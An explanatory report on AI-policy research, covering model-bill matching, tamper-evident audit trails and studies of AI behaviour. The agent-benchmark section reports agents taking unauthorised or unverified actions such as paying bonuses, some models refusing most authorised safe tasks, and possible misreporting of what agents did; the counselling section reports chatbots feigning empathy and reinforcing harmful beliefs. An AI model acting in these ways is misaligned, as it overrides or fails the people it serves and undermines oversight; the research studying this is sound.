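The software split each model bill into sentences, ignored those under 10 words, and looked for similar wording in every real bill. Its similarity score depends on how many insertions and deletions would turn one text into the other. A bill counted as "highly similar" if at least 10 sentences from the model bill matched it at 80% or more.

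| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to mid-April | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Five of the twelve bills resembling the Lawyers' Committee's template were in Congress. One of them, the AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, followed the template almost sentence by sentence but dropped its section on data security. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as the explicit foundation for the Act. The bills resembling Workday's and ALEC's templates were all in the states.

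The method can be partly checked against news reporting. In March 2024 Recorded Future News reported that six state bills resembled Workday's template. The software found five of them, along with another bill in Oklahoma. The sixth, Connecticut's SB 2, fell below the software's threshold.

A match also doesn't prove that a legislator copied a template. The Lawyers' Committee released its model bill in December 2023, yet four of the matching bills date from that year. The committee's drafters may have borrowed from those bills, or the bills and the model may share an older source. The researchers analysed only the latest version of each bill, so legislators may also have added the matching wording later. Pham and colleagues similarly warned that they did not know when, or whether, legislators had received Workday's template, and that some of the 2023 bills might have influenced it instead.

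The fall in Workday matches from five to one is also hard to interpret. The researchers suggested that press coverage and opposition to the template might have contributed, but the 2025 figure covers less than four months.

The test has two other weaknesses. A fixed threshold of 10 is easier to reach with a long template, such as the Lawyers' Committee's, because more sentences might match. The score also doesn't reflect legal meaning. If a legislator changes "shall" to "may" in a long sentence, a duty becomes an option, but the text still matches almost perfectly. The search is therefore most useful for finding bills to compare line by line.

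### Drawing definitions as a graph

Small changes in wording matter most in a bill's definitions, because the definitions determine whom the law covers. Pham and colleagues drew these definitions as a directed graph, a diagram in which each point is a defined term and arrows run from each term to the other defined terms used in its definition.

In the AI Civil Rights Act, this revealed a circle:

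"process" → "personal data" → "de-identified data" → "process"

The Act defines "process" as carrying out operations on personal data. Its definition of "personal data" excludes de-identified data, and its definition of "de-identified data" relies on the word "process", so the definitions are circular. The researchers thought the drafters could easily fix this by removing "personal data" from the definition of "process" and specifying the kind of data wherever the Act uses the word.

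The Fair Credit Reporting Act, an existing law that protects people when companies compile credit reports and background checks on them, contains circular definitions. It defines a "consumer report" partly as information from a "consumer reporting agency", and defines such an agency as a business that gathers information in order to supply "consumer reports". Data brokers, which collect and sell personal information, have used these definitions to argue that they are not such agencies, do not sell such reports, and so are exempt from some of the law's requirements. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, recognised the circularity when it considered whether the law applied to data brokers. If an employer buys a broker's file on a job applicant, the applicant's protections could depend on how a court reads the two definitions.

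Counting the arrows can also show which definitions deserve the most attention. The American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, a federal bill, defines 60 terms. Thirty-six of the definitions use the term "individual", so changing its meaning would affect much of the bill. The definition of "sensitive covered data" uses 18 other terms, the most of any definition.

A low count is harder to interpret. The definitions of "state" and "clear and conspicuous" use no other defined terms, but the first is a list of places and the second may be too vague. They look the same in the graph, so a lawyer still has to tell them apart.

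Such graphs are hard to make automatically because legislatures publish bills in different formats, and some provide only PDFs. Pham and colleagues recommended a standard format with tags linking each term to its definition.

### Can the analysis be neutral?

CNTR decided not to grade bills because people might take a grade as support for one proposal over another. Venkatasubramanian said of the portal, "This is not advocacy," in The Brown Daily Herald's *Brown researchers launch database breaking down world of AI legislation*.

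Other descriptions of the project are harder to reconcile with this. Tomo Lazovich, who leads AISLE's policy team, told the same newspaper that the team also wanted to think critically about "what should be in some of these bills". CNTR promises a "legislative scorecard" on its project page, and the Legislation Lab's page gives the goal as evaluating "how effective these policies are". Yes-or-no questions about a bill's text can't measure effectiveness, because a bill's effects depend on enforcement and on how companies respond.

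Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that no policy analysis can be free of values, because someone has to choose what to measure, how to weight it and how to present it. They think these choices should be visible so that others can dispute them. Their tool, developed at Harvard, measures how strongly a policy emphasises safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. AISLE has no category for national security, antitrust or industrial policy, so its spider graph could look almost empty for a detailed bill on one of these.

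CNTR partly meets this demand for openness. It has published the version 1 questions, glossary and list of bills, so a critic can see what it chose to measure.

The partnership with the ACLU makes neutrality harder. The ACLU paid for the joint report and had endorsed the AI Civil Rights Act, one of the report's main examples. Venkatasubramanian had also served on the board of the ACLU in Utah. The report discloses the endorsement, points out a flaw in the Act and applies the same matching threshold to all three model bills, so the endorsement is unlikely to have changed the counts. It could still have affected which bills the researchers examined closely, and their advice on fixing the Act's definitions would help a bill that the ACLU wants Congress to pass.

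### Use outside the centre

The portal has received little independent assessment so far. The MacArthur Foundation's *CNTR AISLE Portal Makes Sense of AI Policy Bills in the US* mostly repeats the centre's description, and the foundation is one of the centre's funders.

There is also no evidence that legislators use the portal. At the launch, Lazovich told Brown University of a hope that legislators and their staff might one day search it for other states' approaches while drafting their own bills. CNTR's later account of the first scoring group doesn't name any legislator who has done so. For now, a legislator who searched the library would find many related bills but few profiles.

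The centre plans to add AI-generated insights and comparisons between states, which could help close that gap. Carvão and colleagues warn that when commercial language models score legislation, the results vary with the model and the wording of the prompt, and the values behind them are rarely visible. CNTR could check a model's answers against the 136 bills that students have already scored before applying it to the rest of the library.

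## Research on recording and testing what AI systems do

Many of the bills CNTR reads would require companies to document and test their AI systems. These requirements help only if outsiders can later find out what a company did and the tests measure the right things. Researchers connected to the centre have worked on both problems.

### What an investigator lacks today

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imaginary bank that uses a chatbot to answer mortgage questions. The bank takes a language model from an outside provider and trains it further on old customer service transcripts. A risk committee approves the model and the transcripts. Engineers then write the chatbot's standing instructions, connect it to current mortgage rates and release it to some of the bank's customers. Loan officers still make the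 lending decisions.

Months later, a customer complains. The chatbot recommended a mortgage, and the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, said it was unsuitable for the customer's income. To investigate, the bank needs to know:

- which version of the model was answering that day;
- which instructions and settings it was using;
- which customers were supposed to have access;
- who approved the release, and on what conditions;
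- whether anyone made an emergency change, and who authorised it.

In many companies these facts are scattered across engineers' logs, configuration files and emails, and some were never written down. Existing records help only partly. A model card, a standard summary of a model's abilities and limits, describes a single release. Engineers' tracking software records technical changes, but often not who approved them or why. The bank may therefore be unable to identify who should answer for the decision, which is the first step in holding anyone accountable.

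### Capture, store and use

Ojewale and colleagues propose a three-layer audit trail, a dated record of technical changes and human approvals that makes later tampering detectable.

The capture layer collects events. Small pieces of software called emitters add an entry when training starts, a test finishes, a new version goes live or a safety filter blocks something. People enter their own decisions, which are of three types:

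- An approval authorises a step, such as releasing the chatbot to a pilot group.
- A risk waiver allows an exception to a normal control, within a set time or scope. The bank might launch before finishing one of its usual tests, for example.
- An attestation is a formal statement that something is true, such as that the bank has the right to use the transcripts.

Each decision entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, what the decision covers and any conditions.

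The store layer keeps all the entries in order in one log, and software can add entries only at the end. The use layer lets an auditor check the log for tampering, pick out the entries about one model, and compare two releases. For instance, the auditor could see whether engineers changed the chatbot's instructions before or after the committee approved it.

Regulators could base rules on this format. A rule might require an approval before every release of a high-risk system, and software could then flag any release without one. The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk systems, and the proposal adds the kind of detail that such general requirements omit.

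### How the log reveals an edit

The log relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that serves as its fingerprint. Changing a single letter produces a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's fingerprint from that entry's content and the previous entry's fingerprint:

fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n* + fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)

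The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS". The software uses SHA-256, a standard hash function that produces 64-character fingerprints. The example below uses invented four-character ones.

| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March: version 2 passes its tests | GENESIS | a41f |
| 2 | 10 March: committee approves version 2 for pilot customers only | a41f | 7c02 |
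| 3 | 12 March: engineers release version 2 to all customers | 7c02 | e95b |

The release broke the committee's condition. Suppose that after the complaint a manager changes entry 2 to "approves version 2 for all customers". An auditor's software recomputes the fingerprint from the new text and a41f, and gets 19d6. The log still has 7c02, so the software reports a mismatch at entry 2.

The manager could replace 7c02 with 19d6, but then entry 3 would no longer fit, because its fingerprint depends on 7c02. To hide the edit, the manager would also have to recompute every later entry. Someone who controls the whole log can do that in seconds, and the rewritten chain will pass the check.

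A chain kept by one party therefore isn't enough to convince anyone else. One remedy is for each writer to sign their entries with a private digital key, so the manager would also need the committee's key to rewrite the chain. Another is anchoring, which means sending fingerprints to an outside timestamping service. If that service had received e95b on 12 March, its record would expose the rewritten chain.

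Anchoring also deals with a weakness that Ojewale and colleagues understate. They write that rechecking the chain shows whether anyone has cut entries from the log. But if the manager deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain. Only someone who knows the latest fingerprint, or how many entries there should be, would notice.

None of these methods ensures that a log's entries are true or that the log is complete. If an engineer never records an emergency change, the chain will preserve a log that omits it.

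### An untested prototype

The researchers wrote a small open-source program, which they call a proof of concept rather than a full system. It connects to common software for training and running models, has a form for the three types of decision, and checks the hash chain. Whoever installs it has to protect confidential entries themselves. The researchers describe the integration as easy, but don't measure the staff time or computing power it takes.

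The paper reports no test in a working organisation. The bank is hypothetical, and so is a second scenario in which a health system's note-writing assistant may have contributed to delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. Ojewale and colleagues leave it to future field experiments to find out whether a trail changes how people behave.

Even a perfect trail shows the order of events, but not what caused them. It could show that engineers changed the chatbot's instructions the day before the bad advice, but the bank would still have to work out whether the change caused it. A busy system can also produce millions of entries, and an employer could use them to monitor its staff. The researchers recommend keeping personal data to a minimum and logging who reads the trail.

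### Agents that should stop and ask

An audit trail is most useful after something has gone wrong, but some mistakes are hard to undo. This is especially true of mistakes made by agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as paying a bonus or deleting a database. In *What Benchmarks Don't Measure*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) studied whether agents hold back when they lack information or permission. The paper won the best paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI agents, according to Brown CS.

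They define compliance bias as a structural tendency to proceed even when it isn't safe. They trace it to training in which people rate a model's answers, because raters tend to prefer confident answers that complete the task. Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, then reinforce the bias by rewarding completion. The paper cites earlier research which found that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not train any models to test it.

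They identify three situations in which an agent should pause:

- In a specification gap, information is missing. A user asks for a $500 bonus for Sarah, and the company has two Sarahs.
- In a verification gap, the agent can't confirm the state of things. It has restarted a server but doesn't know whether the server is running again.
- In an authority gap, nobody with the right to do so has approved the action. A user without the necessary rank asks for a $5,000 bonus.

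The experiment used 144 scenarios in a simulated workplace, covering personnel and computer operations. In 120 hazardous scenarios the agent should have paused, and in 24 safe ones the user had already given explicit approval. Three metrics describe the results:

- The safety rate is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped or gave a warning.
- The usability rate is the share of safe scenarios in which it completed the task.
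- The informed refusal rate is the share of stops in which it named the specific problem, such as a missing employee number.

The first two need to be read together, since an agent that refuses everything would score 100% for safety and 0% for usability.

Each model worked under three conditions. In the baseline, it had no policy on pausing. In the prompt-only condition, its instructions were to avoid guessing and to check before sensitive actions. In the checkpoint condition, separate software also intercepted each action. It looked for missing information, checked whether the action had taken effect, and used a second AI model to judge whether the user had authorised it. The table gives the safety rate followed by the usability rate for each of the seven models, which the paper calls model families.

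| Model | Baseline | Prompt-only | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% / 70.8% | 77.5% / 79.2% | 90.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% / 25.0% | 75.8% / 4.2% | 90.8% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |
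| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% / 54.2% | 77.5% / 66.7% | 88.3% / 83.3% |

At baseline, Llama went ahead in about half of the hazardous scenarios, while the two Claude models failed to complete most of the safe ones. The researchers call both patterns compliance bias, though they define the term as proceeding too readily, and refusing an authorised request is the opposite.

Written instructions had unpredictable effects. They made GPT-4o safer but cut the number of safe tasks it completed from 19 out of 24 to one, whereas both Gemini models became safer and completed more safe tasks. Every model was safest with the checkpoint, which also raised usability above the baseline for every model except Llama, whose usability fell from 91.7% to 75%.

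At baseline, the informed refusal rate ranged from 49.2% for Llama to 95.6% for Claude Opus. With the checkpoint, it was 100% for every model, but only because the software always attaches a reason when it blocks something.

### How far to trust the checkpoint result

The comparison has a serious confounding factor. In a longer version of the paper, *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian say that the checkpoint agents received an extra instruction not to ask for confirmation again once a user had agreed. The safe scenarios test whether agents do this, so the instruction could account for much of the gain in usability over the prompt-only condition. The experiment can't separate the instruction's effect from the software's, but giving the prompt-only agents the same instruction would.

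The baseline wasn't neutral either. Its instructions included "Do not delay", so it's hard to tell how much of the haste came from training and how much from obeying the prompt.

The sample also has only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the usability rate by about four percentage points. These scenarios probably come from only four original situations, because the researchers started from 24 situations in total and had an AI model write five variations of each. In the baseline and prompt-only conditions, an AI judge saw only the agent's final message, so it could have missed cases where the agent misreported what it had done.

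Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call the results preliminary. They also acknowledge that their framework favours explicit, documented permission, while people in some workplaces give permission verbally or after the fact.

Other researchers are testing the same ability. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a later benchmark, describes a test of whether coding agents leave a problem alone when somebody has already fixed it. Another test makes some tasks impossible, for example by removing an item the agent needs, and measures how quickly the agent stops.

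### Chatbots as counsellors

Judging how a therapy chatbot behaves takes people who know the profession, because there is no list of required fields to check. In October 2025, Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues published an 18-month study with such people, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. Members of the team are affiliated with CNTR, according to Brown University's *New study* (2025), though Venkatasubramanian is not an author.

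Seven peer counsellors trained in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts, instructed chatbots to use CBT methods. The counsellors then held 110 sessions with the chatbots, playing the client, and discussed the results in regular group meetings.

Three licensed clinical psychologists separately reviewed another 27 simulated sessions. To avoid putting real clients at risk, the researchers took public transcripts of conversations with human counsellors and had a chatbot write the counsellor's replies. They checked the problems against professional codes, mainly that of the American Psychological Association (APA). Its standards require psychologists to avoid harm, avoid unfair discrimination and work within the limits of their competence.

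The team grouped the problems into 15 violations under five themes.

| Theme | Violations |
|---|---|
| Lack of contextual adaptation | Applying one method rigidly; dismissing the client's experience |
| Poor therapeutic collaboration | Dominating the conversation; imposing solutions; endorsing harmful beliefs; wrongly blaming clients for their own distress |
| Deceptive empathy | Using phrases such as "I understand"; posing as a companion |
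| Unfair discrimination | Gender bias; cultural bias; religious bias |
| Lack of safety and crisis management | Leaving users to spot mistakes; mishandling crises; failing to refer clients to experts; abandoning them |

In one simulated session, a client believed that her father wished she had never been born. The chatbot acknowledged the feeling and called it a heavy burden. The psychologists objected that this reinforced the belief, whereas a CBT therapist would have helped her question it. In another session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot replied that it could not help and suggested talking to a professional or someone trusted, but it gave no crisis line.

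The study shows that these failures occur, but not how often. It has no comparison group of human counsellors assessed in the same way. The psychologists referred to "the chatbot" in their comments, so they knew they weren't judging a person, and this may have made them stricter. Some of the apparent gender bias may have come from the platform's content filter rather than the model. A peer counsellor found that the system flagged messages about female perpetrators but not about male ones.

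The counsellors worked from May 2023 to October 2024 with GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and two Claude 3 models. Companies have since released several newer generations of models. A newer chatbot may be better at giving out a crisis number, but deceptive empathy is less likely to disappear, because the psychologists objected to any reply in which a chatbot implied that it had feelings or experiences of its own.

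The researchers have published the 27 simulated sessions with the psychologists' comments, so others could repeat that part of the study on current models. Automated tests are a cheaper alternative. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026) scores models from 1 to 5 on each of the APA code's five general principles, such as integrity and justice. These tests make it easier to compare many models but may miss problems that a clinician would notice in a long conversation.

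Iftikhar told Brown University that human therapists can make the same mistakes but answer to governing boards and can be held liable for malpractice. No established regulatory framework held chatbots accountable in the same way.

### Mapping the technology behind intimate image abuse

Many companies can contribute to a single harm, which makes it harder to decide whom to hold responsible. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) examined AI-generated intimate images that people make or share without the consent of the person shown. Most of the victims are women and girls. When authorities or companies remove one image, app or website, another often replaces it.

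The researchers drew on more than a hundred sources, including academic papers, journalism, laws, advocacy groups' reports and platforms' terms of service. They grouped the technologies by the part each plays in the abuse, and looked for more sources where they found gaps. They included a technology only if several sources documented its role. The resulting map has 11 categories in five groups.

| Role | Categories | Example of an intervention |
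|---|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets; AI models; the apps and sites that give access to them | San Francisco sued 16 websites in 2024, and ten have shut down |
| Distribution | Public platforms and private channels (one category) | The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act makes platforms remove reported images within 48 hours |
| Spread and discovery | Creator communities; search engines; advertising platforms; app stores | In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to block such content and tools |
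| Infrastructure | Platforms for software developers; essential service providers | A provider cut off a large site in 2025, and the site closed |
| Payment | Payment processors | The attorneys general asked payment companies to refuse sellers |

The map makes it easier to compare interventions that otherwise look alike. The TAKE IT DOWN Act acts only on distribution. It can get an image removed only after a victim finds and reports it, and it does nothing to stop someone from making another. The San Francisco lawsuit targeted creation, so it could prevent new images. The provider's decision affected several parts of the map because the site it cut off hosted images and brought together the people who made them.

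The same method works for state laws, which matters because synthetic content was the largest cluster among the AI bills the centre studied with the ACLU. Ding and colleagues compare two state laws on sexual deepfakes that place duties on different companies. An Arkansas law allows the state to sue developers of image generators that lack reasonable safeguards, while a California law requires social media companies to provide a way to report images.

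The map shows what an intervention targets but doesn't measure how much abuse it prevents. Ding and colleagues suggest that withdrawing essential services would work about as well against smaller sites. Their evidence is a single closure, and their history of the problem includes a community that moved to a new site after a platform banned it. They recommend a shared database that tracks all 11 categories over time, so researchers can see whether an intervention reduces the abuse or only moves it. No such database existed when they wrote the paper.
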